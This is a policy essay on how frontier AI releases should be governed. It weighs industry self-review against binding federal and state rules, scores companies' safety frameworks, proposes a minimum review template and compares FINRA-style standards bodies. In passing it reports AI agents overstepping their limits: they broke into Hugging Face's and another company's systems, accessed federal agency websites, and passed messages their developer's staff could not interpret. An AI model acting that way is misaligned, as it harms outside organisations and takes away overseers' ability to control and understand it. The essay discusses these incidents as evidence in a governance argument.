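In May 2023, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said on television that "there's no way a nonindustry person can understand what is possible". He reasoned that good rules depend on understanding what models can do, so the companies should regulate themselves. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* contrasted this with the view of OpenAI's leaders, who wanted an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict their deployment.

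Schmidt's objection had some merit in 2023, when governments had hardly begun to test frontier models. Since then, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, and METR has found that part of an Anthropic risk report understated how fast the company was progressing. Both had access to the models or to internal data, and employed people who could interpret what they saw. Working in the industry does not guarantee understanding either, since OpenAI's own staff did not understand the messages between its agents.

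In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's policy proposals, Khan (2026) pointed out that nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Companies lack these measurements too, so the gap is no reason to leave the judgement to them. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organisation, thinks the government could acquire the model access, methods and staff it needs to run its own evaluations.

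The cost would be small compared with the industry's revenue. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Anthropic's sales were running at $65 billion a year in August, a rate that brings in $100 million in less than 14 hours. Hiring would be harder than finding the budget, because AI companies compete for the few people who can do the work.

A government short of experts may also borrow its methods from the companies it oversees. Discussing recursive self-improvement (RSI), Khan warned that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous". Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI compared regulators to referees, who have to be separate from the players. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), he argued that government should have the authority despite the limits of its present abilities.

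Giving a government agency an immediate veto over releases would go too far, because an agency that cannot interpret test results will block some models and approve others for bad reasons. But the agency can start testing models before it has that power, so its staff can learn how to interpret the results. Congress can also leave technical details out of the statute so that experts can update them. A company's reviewers would still be useful, because they have followed the model throughout its development and can tell government testers where to look.

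### Each company is responsible for its own products and can pace itself

Kinnard reported that Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Zuckerberg have played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for making its products safe. Sacks made a similar argument when Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in September. He told them to go ahead without asking for anything in return, and argued that they could agree among themselves not to create superintelligence if they did not want it to exist (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

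One industry objection is that a regulator would add only delay, because companies already have the means and the motive to be careful. On this view, a company controls its own models and can stop work on them whenever it likes, and if it sells something dangerous, customers will leave and injured people will sue.

OpenAI gave this view some support when it paused training twice and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Zuckerberg's example, the delay of Meta's Muse model, is less convincing because failures were reported the week the model shipped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects voluntary slowdowns to become common, according to The Next Web (2026).

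Pachocki also signed the July letter asking the US government to help pace AI development, presumably because companies find it hard to slow down alone. Zuckerberg's argument about China implies the same difficulty. If the United States can lose its lead through a month's delay, Meta can also fall behind other American developers that way. A company that believed this would be reluctant to pause unless its rivals did too.

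Market pressure also comes mainly from customers, but the harm may fall on other people. Hugging Face, for example, had not bought the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems. A Meta model hacked another company days before Zuckerberg published his essay, as Chan and Ortutay reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026).

Lawsuits can help these victims, but a company can pay only what it has. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. If one of its models did $2 trillion of damage, the company's entire value would cover less than half, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent an accident that large. Payment also comes after the accident, so it does little for the people who died.

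Sacks is right to oppose an approval process that would replace product liability. If official approval protected a company from lawsuits, the company would have less reason to look for dangers the testers had missed. But lawmakers can require approval and keep liability too. In addition to its AI Act, the European Union starts applying strict product liability to standalone software on 9 December 2026, so a victim does not have to prove negligence.

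Huang also argued to Axios in July that policymakers should not restrict AI because of scenarios that have not happened, and he called some of the fears "science fiction" (*Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). This is a fair warning about speculative rules, but agents breaking into other organisations' computers stopped being speculative that same month. By the end of September, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). Sacks still told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the worry was "becoming a panic".

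Internal review could take the place of regulation if every company could be relied on to pace itself, but OpenAI's record shows only that one company sometimes stops. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". A law matters most for the company with the worst internal review, which good reviews at other companies do not improve.

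Zuckerberg doesn't fully rely on self-restraint either. He writes in his essay that no one, himself included, should decide alone how superintelligence reaches the public. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them, and he would like an industry-wide version. Since he can replace Meta's directors, an industry-wide version would be a more convincing check.

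### Binding rules would entrench the largest companies

Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, by which he means using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Huang suggested to Axios, without naming anyone, that some companies hoped for regulations that would favour them.

The economic part of the charge does not depend on anyone's motives. Complying with a rule requires lawyers, security staff and testers, and much of the cost is the same for large and small companies. Small companies may be unable to afford it, which would reduce competition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the staff and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb".

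Suppose tests and audits cost $10 million a year. That is about 0.015% of Anthropic's $65 billion in revenue, but 10% of revenue for a start-up with $100 million. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, as California's law does from its main duties, the start-up pays nothing and the smallest company covered pays 2% of its revenue.

Amodei's main reply is to point to exemptions. He says that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training costs. Kahn adds that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite plenty of regulation. Large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but diners are still better off with food safety laws.

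An exemption stops helping a start-up once the company outgrows it. Khan compared the audit and testing requirements in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up tries to enter the frontier. Their effect on competition depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays. A company training a frontier model already spends heavily on computing, so a testing fee is unlikely to stop it. Waiting could do more harm, because OpenAI can sell its older models during a three-month queue, but a start-up with one product might run out of money. A law therefore needs a deadline for the testers, and the government could pay for a new entrant's first evaluation.

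Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries. In September, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few dominant companies writing them. He called their request for relief from competition law an attempt to form a cartel.

Gomez's best example is the history of credit rating agencies. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission chose three agencies whose bond ratings would count under its rules, without publishing how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. The companies whose securities were being rated paid the agencies, which later gave top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

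This history is a reason to avoid a closed list of evaluators paid by the companies they judge. CAISI could repeat the mistake if it certified AI auditors under OpenAI's plan and kept the criteria vague, but could avoid it by publishing the criteria and letting any organisation apply. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, and that this might be faster than building a private auditing industry.

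The objection is useful for drafting a law, but it doesn't support relying on internal review instead. A large company can also afford a better review board than a small one, and without a law it can set the norms that everyone else has to follow.

### Control over releases concentrates power and harms open weights

Zuckerberg's main worry in his August essay is concentrated power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He thinks cybersecurity works the same way, because defenders with powerful AI would repair their systems.

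He argues that powerful AI is dangerous when only a few hold it, and that if everyone has it, people will check one another. In his view, restricting releases leaves it with a few companies and the government, so society should spread it widely, partly through open weights. He says the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading companies train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Sacks similarly said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

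Opponents of binding regulation gained a strong example in June, when officials helped choose GPT-5.6's first customers without any published rule. A government with a permanent veto could favour its friends in the same way.

In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, however, Daly called the choice between elite control and distribution by Meta a false one, since governments could also check a powerful company by requiring independent audits, regulating risky uses or making it pay for harm. None of these requires an official to decide who may use a model. Requiring companies to publish test results even spreads power, because more people can then judge the company's decision.

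The claim that people will check one another also depends on defence keeping up with attack. This is plausible for software in the long run, but an attacker needs only one weakness, and a hospital may take weeks to install a patch. Zuckerberg accepts that critical systems need extra protection in the near term. Defence is harder still in biology, because giving everyone the ability to design a pathogen would not protect anyone from it, and vaccines take time to develop and distribute. Khan noted that attackers may have the advantage in parts of biology.

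Zuckerberg would concentrate on controlling dangerous materials and adjust the strategy if harmful cases started to appear. Controlling materials is sensible, since a pathogen needs physical ingredients. But adjusting only after harm appears fits badly with open weights, because nobody could recall the copies of the model after an attack.

His plan for early government access also has a weakness. Officials would receive the most powerful models before the public, and he allows for a period when they might have an advantage in using them. Someone who fears government tyranny ought to want strict limits on what agencies could do with those models.

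Some rules would burden developers of open-weight models for no good reason. A law might, for example, require developers to report every serious incident involving their models, even though they cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. A better rule would focus on tests before publication and apply only to models with dangerous abilities. Amodei says he favours rules that leave room for open weights while addressing their specific risks. He also points out that open models solve only part of the problem of concentration, because people still need computing power to run them.

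Meta itself does not publish all its models. On the day the essay appeared, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under an open licence, and Zuckerberg promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. He says Meta will release "some" open models.

His argument is strongest against a secret government veto. It also counts against relying on internal review alone, because letting a handful of executives decide what billions of people may use also concentrates power.

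### Differing state laws and OpenAI's federal blueprint

A company usually releases a model in every American state at once. If the states use different definitions, deadlines and forms, it has to comply with all of them, which costs money without making the model safer. OpenAI concludes that Congress should set one national standard and override state laws on the same risks (preemption).

For now, a company can often comply with every state's law by following the strictest one. If it reports an incident within New York's 72 hours, it has also met California's 15-day limit. OpenAI weakens its own case by describing the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing common requirements. Khan is less sure that the laws fit together easily, because existing rules at different levels of government use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats. The burden of complying with several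 laws is probably real but modest. The remedy is another law, so the objection is not a reason to rely on internal review instead.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) set out the remedy on 2 June, the day Trump signed his executive order on frontier models. The company calls this "reverse federalism", because Congress would copy rules the states had worked out first. Developers would have to test for severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect unreleased weights. Large developers would also need an annual independent audit. Companies that broke the rules would face penalties, and there would be no blanket protection from lawsuits. States would keep their powers in other areas, such as protecting children.

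The blueprint would also make CAISI permanent. Once it had enough experts, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed a deadline set by law. Trump's order gave the main technical role to the NSA, while OpenAI prefers a civilian body, as SiliconANGLE noted in *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

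Khan's main criticism is that state laws could be gone before the federal system worked. Congress could override them in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests and a supply of qualified auditors. OpenAI says the override should come with the federal framework "in place", but a rushed bill might override state laws before then. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one was operating.

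The deadline is another weakness, because CAISI has averaged about two evaluations a month. If five developers each submitted a model in the same month and the law allowed 30 days, CAISI might finish two and the other three could go on sale without a completed test. Khan noted that the system would bind companies least when CAISI was busiest, and suggested a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. That would work if extensions were short and CAISI had to explain each one.

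Khan also questioned the secrecy that the blueprint allows. A developer could remove trade secrets and sensitive details from its public reports, and the annual auditor would not check whether it had removed too much. Khan proposed that companies file a complete version confidentially with a regulator. The blueprint also asks for legal certainty so that rivals can work together on safety. Competition law already lets companies share warnings about cyberattacks, but Khan warned that a broader exemption could let them coordinate on release standards and keep newcomers out, which is close to the cartel that Gomez and Sacks fear.

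OpenAI's calls for regulation became more urgent over the summer. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented the state laws as progress towards a national standard. By 9 September, OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. It also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The company would keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. It endorsed four more California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors, and Lehane wrote that the company had changed its mind about some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities.

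Amodei supports giving the government power to block releases. Anthropic's June plan would also let officials reverse a deployment, and Khan compared it to the way the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft. Parekh describes Amodei's November proposals as "a federal floor, not a ceiling", so states could still set stricter rules. OpenAI's approach of overriding the states would make the rules more consistent, but a federal floor is safer while nobody knows whether the federal system will work.

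### Commercial interests on both sides

The companies disagree about how far the law should go, and each would gain from the policy it prefers.

| Company | Position on binding rules | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mandatory tests, with a government power to block | Sells closed models, so limits on open weights would hurt some of its rivals |
| OpenAI | Mandatory tests, without a power to block | Also sells mainly closed models, and wants control of its launch dates |
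| Meta | Early government access, without delaying releases | Competes partly through open models and trails the leading companies |
| Nvidia | No restrictions based on hypothetical dangers | Sells chips, so it gains from fast growth |
| Cohere | Standards based on evidence, which the largest companies do not control | Competes with those companies for business customers |

In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models, and that closed-model developers stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of those models. OpenAI has since written that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Nvidia is a major supplier to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta makes its money largely from advertising, which Zuckerberg's essay never mentions, according to PPC Land's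 *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*.

Political money and investors' interests are also involved. Leading the Future, a political fund that says it supports a "strong and thoughtful" national framework, had $31 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the June restrictions "hugely bearish", because delays to the most valuable products could lower the companies' valuations.

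An interested party can still be right. Even if Sacks were correct about Anthropic's motives, a well-chosen threshold would protect small companies. A rule based on an imaginary danger would also still be bad if Huang's only concern were selling chips. Motive matters more when a company makes a factual claim that others cannot check. Anthropic's warnings about open weights would be more persuasive if CAISI tested the same models and found the same dangers. Meta's claim that the United States could lose its lead through a month's delay also needs testing by someone who does not sell AI.

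When a company proposes a rule that would cost it money, that is some evidence of sincerity. Amodei's plan would slow Anthropic's research, and a power to block releases could be applied to the company, as the export order was in June. But this evidence is not decisive, because a market leader may gain from a rule that slows everyone. OpenAI's opposition to a veto suits its business, but Khan accepts that keeping a single government censor out of release decisions is a legitimate aim.

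Companies that oppose a statute may still face government restrictions without one. No American law required official approval in June, but the government restricted models from two companies anyway. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that Altman called the handling of GPT-5.6 "very productive", while Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, saw "far too much confusion". Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation because "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

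## Whether one company's review can be a template for others

A company without a release review could copy most of one from published documents. OpenAI has described its procedure in detail, and METR's *Published company policies* collects other developers' safety frameworks, along with example drafts by METR. But a review also depends on things a company can't copy from another developer, namely its models, staff and directors, and the consequences of ignoring the result.

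### What has to be true for a review to transfer

One company's review can be a template for another's only if their models are similar enough for a test score to mean the same thing. A 60% threshold on a hacking test makes sense for Heron, the invented coding agent, because its maker can watch how customers use it and cut off their access. The same score would be more worrying in a model with published weights, and almost irrelevant in a tool that books hospital appointments.

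A company that copies another's review process also needs staff who can find a model's dangerous abilities. Unskilled testers get low scores from a strong model on tests for these abilities, which makes the model look safer than it is. A company that adopts OpenAI's thresholds without similarly skilled testers will tend to approve models that OpenAI would have restricted.

Directors have to be willing to lose revenue. That is harder at a start-up with one product than it was at OpenAI, which had other new models to sell when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The start-up's directors would face much more pressure to decide that a failed test was unfair.

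A company must also face consequences for ignoring the review's result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Grok 4 also scored above the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, had no such thresholds. At the time, no regulator could fine xAI for omitting the model card or dropping the thresholds.

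A company can hire better testers and appoint tougher directors, but only customers, regulators or courts can impose a penalty that the company cannot waive.

### How far practice has already converged

Most leading developers now have frameworks with similar headings. In December 2025, METR checked 12 published frameworks for nine common elements. All 12 companies described safeguards for deployed models, some kind of oversight and a way of updating the policy, and 11 covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine stated when they would halt a deployment, and eight stated when they would halt development. Only seven committed to testing that would bring out a model's full abilities.

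The frameworks share headings but cover quite different risks. OpenAI's deals with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, while Cohere's concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, tried to measure how much each company had promised. They scored the same 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept in each area. Scores run from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others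 checked them.

| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |
| Best existing provision on every criterion | 54% | 75% |

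The bottom row is the most useful for designing a template. A company that copied the best provision already in use on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, probably because banks and airlines developed risk committees and internal audits long ago. AI companies could adopt these without new research, but seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

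For some parts of a review, no company offers a good template. No company scored above 10% on setting a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The scores measure what companies promise in their documents, and a company can do more or less than it promises. Companies also get credit for having a procedure whether or not it is any good. OpenAI got 90% for having an advisory committee, although management can overrule that committee, and 50% on a separate criterion about challenging management. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, covered a wider range of behaviour and put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead.

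Three of the study's top four scores are for frameworks that the companies have since replaced, supplemented or started to rewrite. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0, issued in February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally, and the policy is now at version 3.4. OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May and was rewriting its main framework by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The study also predates the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

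xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs while the study was under way. xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed the names of the internal councils that reviewed its models and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". Neither gave a clear reason. Anthropic did explain its change at length, so outsiders could at least argue with it.

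In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which grades companies on more than their frameworks, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. A company looking for a template should therefore check the document's date and whether the company that wrote it still follows it.

### A minimum template

The table lists eight parts that almost any developer could copy. The middle column draws mainly on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. The last column matters most because a company could quickly copy the wording of all eight parts.

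| Part | Existing version to start from | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| A list of everything that needs review | OpenAI's rule covering new and updated deployments | Every model that staff or customers can reach has a finished review |
| Tests of the model's full abilities | OpenAI's methods for drawing out abilities | A second team, given the same time, does not get a much higher score |
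| A numerical target for safeguards | None | The safeguards meet the target against attacks their engineers have not seen |
| A person outside the product team who can hold a release | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The person holds back a mock release with a serious planted fault |
| Notice to directors when management overrules reviewers | None; OpenAI's board committee can ask for reports | Directors receive the reasons before the launch |
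| Anonymous reporting by staff | Anthropic and G42 | Staff use it, and some reports lead to changes |
| Emergency drills | NVIDIA's regular safety drills | Staff stop the model within a set time in a surprise drill |
| An outside audit | G42's yearly audit | The auditor publishes findings that the company did not edit |

A mock release, in which someone slips a file with a serious fault into the normal review queue, would help a company that has never built a dangerous model. Its reviewers may have approved every release so far because every release was safe, or because they approve everything. If they approve the planted file, the company learns of the weakness in its review before a real release has such a fault.

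Sixteen of the 65 top scores in the study went to companies outside the five leading developers, so smaller companies can evidently write good rules. But Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with weaker models may find it easier to make strict promises because it seldom has to act on them.

The table contains no thresholds or safety margins. Each company has to work those out from its own models and from what it can still do after release.

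### Applying it to three companies

Heron's maker, the large closed developer, can use all eight parts largely unchanged. Its hardest problem is commercial pressure to release. If Heron brings in 40% of its revenue, for example, the person who can hold a release should not receive a bonus tied to sales. The company also uses its agents in its own research, so its list has to include models that no customer will ever use.

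Plover, the second company, publishes its weights. Its testers first have to remove the model's refusals and fine-tune it for hacking, as a criminal would. This version solves 90 of the 200 tasks that Heron's testers used, or 45%. With Heron's margin of 12 points, the adjusted score would be 57%, just below the 60% threshold. But that margin covers only six months, because Heron's maker can reverse its decision later. Plover can't take back published weights, so it uses a margin of 20 points, which is how much its older models improved over two years in other people's hands. This brings the adjusted score to 65%.

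Heron's maker could sell that model with ordinary safeguards, while Plover should not publish it. Plover also has fewer choices. It can publish the weights, keep them private or publish a weaker model, because strong safeguards and limiting access to approved customers do little once anyone can download the model. It could first offer the model through its own servers for three months and watch how people use it. Any outside check has to come before publication. OpenAI's open-weight release, gpt-oss, is a precedent. METR recommended changes to OpenAI's danger tests for it, then published the details along with OpenAI's response.

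Wren, the third company, has 14 employees and sells a tool that uses another company's model to sort hospital referral letters. Wren has no way to test whether that model could help design a pathogen, and no reason to try, because the supplier should have done so. Wren needs to know what the supplier tested, which version of the model its tool uses and when that version will change.

Wren's own tests should cover what it has added. When the supplier offers an update, Wren runs both versions on old letters, including 120 urgent ones. The old version misses two urgent letters and the new one misses 11, though a general benchmark might well have ranked the new version higher. Wren tells the supplier and stays on the old version, which is possible only if its contract guarantees access to old versions for a few months. Wren also needs a way to sort letters by hand, because it could lose access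 to the model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did with Fable 5 in June.

Wren doesn't need a board. One employee who doesn't work in sales can hold back an update, and the contract can give the hospital the right to see the results and refuse the update. The hospital's right to refuse gives the review a consequence that Wren could not create by itself.

### Imitation and purchasing rules

Frameworks have spread quickly through imitation. The first appeared in September 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 had published one. The French developer Mistral had signed the pledge but not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues checked. It came last in the Future of Life Institute's July ranking but faced no consequences beyond the bad publicity.

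Companies can also imitate each other's weaker rules. OpenAI's framework and the version of Anthropic's framework in the study both let the company relax its safeguards after a less careful rival's release. Google DeepMind's revised framework allowed it to compare its risks with competitors' when deciding on deployment. If every company judges itself by the others, one company lowering its standards can lead the rest to lower theirs.

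Customers such as hospitals, banks or government departments could refuse to buy a model unless the developer shows the evidence in the template's last column. RAND, an American research organisation, has examined a version of this for the US government. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out four ways to improve security at AI developers, based on expert interviews and a study of seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

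| RAND's model | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress creates a regulator that inspects developers and can penalise or suspend them | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers pass an outside assessment before agencies may use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
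| Industry-led certification | A consortium sets standards, lists certified companies and can remove them | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices and share information with government | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements about protecting AI models from theft, misuse and compromise. An assessor can more easily check whether a company encrypts its weights than whether its reviewers were right to approve a release. The ratings for the middle two models may therefore be too high for the purpose of spreading a release review to other companies.

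Purchasing rules reach only companies that want the government's business, and only the models they sell to it. Mitch and colleagues add that if the rules are too strict, developers may stop selling to the government. Agencies can also use their buying power for other ends. The Pentagon, for example, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses. Still, purchasing rules suit companies like Wren, because a hospital knows which mistakes would harm its patients.

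### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

An industry-run regulator could cover every frontier developer without a new government agency. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Thomas proposed the idea in April 2026, Google adopted the structure in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a version in July that received much more attention.

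Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wants the United States to set up a standards body, paid for mostly by the industry. It would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above its thresholds counts as a frontier model.
2. Developers voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. Testers look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
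4. Developers work with the body to fix critical faults that appear after release.
5. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the US market.

The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write its own tests, which developers would not see in advance. It could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. The rules could cover open and closed models from any country, but would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the thresholds. Hassabis told Axios that most of the board would be independent and that the body should ideally be running by the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)).

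The plan would strengthen the template considerably, because every frontier developer would face the same tests, including those whose own testers are weak, and after the fifth step a bad result would have a serious consequence. Axios reported that Amodei wants a federal agency to have the power to impose such a consequence from its first day. Hassabis's sequence has the advantage that nobody would have to comply with a test before it had been shown to work. But the plan sets no date for the fifth step and does not specify who would decide that the tests were ready, so the voluntary period could last for years.

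It also leaves out internal use, so it would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (Council on Foreign Relations), recommends that developers commit money and access together for several years, including access to undeployed models. A company could then not quietly withdraw one while providing the other.

Open weights are another difficulty, because the body could keep a foreign model off American cloud services but not off people's own computers. Hassabis himself expects open models to have much more dangerous abilities within 18 months.

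### The two options in Washington

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, news broke that the White House was considering a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) noted that nobody had yet explained what the tests would cover, who would fund the body or what part the SEC would play.

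By September, the administration was weighing two industry-run options, according to TNW's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*, which cites Politico. One was the FINRA-style body, and the other, from David Sacks, was modeled on the Motion Picture Association, which runs the voluntary American film ratings. Sacks argued that the film industry's standards had prevented more intrusive government action, and said that Elon Musk supported the approach.

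Film ratings are a poor template for reviewing frontier models. A rating helps parents decide what their children watch, and a violent film does little harm to people who don't watch it. A label on OpenAI's agents would not have protected Hugging Face. A ratings scheme could still be useful for products like Wren's, where the buyer bears much of the risk.

Mark Zuckerberg discussed the proposed regulator with President Trump by phone in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg opposed the proposal. Another source told Politico that Trump had placed the call, and that Zuckerberg had not asked him to change his position but wanted the regulator's appointees to share Trump's preference for light regulation. Meta declined to comment. Influencing the choice of appointees could matter as much as opposing the proposal, because appointees decide how strictly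 a regulator applies its rules.

TNW describes the call as part of a pattern in which mandatory reviews become voluntary after industry objects. Its main example is a 90-day compulsory review that became a 30-day voluntary one. The order of events fits this pattern but does not prove that the objections caused the change, since the administration had repeatedly said it did not want a licensing system, according to Fortune (2026). The call does show that a few executives can speak directly to the person making the decision, while the developers and customers it would affect usually cannot.

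### What other fields show

FINRA has powers that the early stage of Hassabis's plan would lack. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) quotes Thomas, who lists mandatory membership, industry funding and a government supervisor that can direct FINRA or veto its decisions. FINRA's rules have the force of law, and members can appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court. Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional. A purely voluntary body would give such critics less to attack, but it could not force anyone to comply.

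FINRA also does little to approve new investment products before they go on sale, as Politico pointed out, while approving products before release would be the AI body's main job. FINRA's experience is therefore more useful as a guide to supervising companies than to judging products.

The number of members matters too. More than 3,000 firms fund FINRA, so losing one would usually have little effect on its budget. If five frontier developers funded an AI body equally, each would provide a fifth of its money, and a threat to stop paying would be hard to ignore. Even FINRA has faced complaints about conflicts of interest, including from Senator Elizabeth Warren. Its public governors outnumber those from industry, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that their interests can shift over time. They propose using only non-industry money to write the standards, letting companies pay for shared testing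 equipment, and giving the evaluations to separate public-interest institutions.

A self-regulatory body has the advantage of speed, which matters because frontier AI changes faster than federal agencies can usually write rules. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) makes this case, even though the newspaper had earlier published a call to abolish such bodies.

Companies paid credit-rating agencies to rate them and could choose which agency to use, so an agency that gave low ratings could lose business to a more generous competitor. A single standards body would remove that choice, though it would still depend on the industry's money. If there were competing AI auditors, companies could again choose among them unless someone else assigned the auditors.

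Hospital ethics boards are the closest precedent for an internal review with real power. US federal rules for research on people require these boards, called institutional review boards, to have at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no other connection to the institution. Hospital officials may stop a study the board has approved, but they may not go ahead with one it has not approved, a restriction that OpenAI's management does not face.

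The government can also punish the whole institution. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, federal officials suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. A hospital director who is thinking about overruling the board has to consider that doing so could halt the hospital's other studies too.

Ethics boards have weaknesses that AI companies could easily repeat. Some are businesses that charge for their reviews. In 2009, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office sent three of them a made-up study of a surgical gel. Two rejected it, but the third approved it, and a real sponsor could have used that one. The mock release in the template uses the same method, which a regulator could also use to test AI auditors.

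Meta's Oversight Board is a precedent from the technology industry. Facebook announced it in 2018, after accepting that executives should not make the most consequential decisions about users' posts on their own. The board has 20 members and makes binding decisions on individual posts (Oversight Board, 2026). On broader policy it can only make recommendations, but Meta has to respond to them. According to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025. This shows that Meta kept its promise to respond, but a response can be a refusal, so the total doesn't show how much Meta changed.

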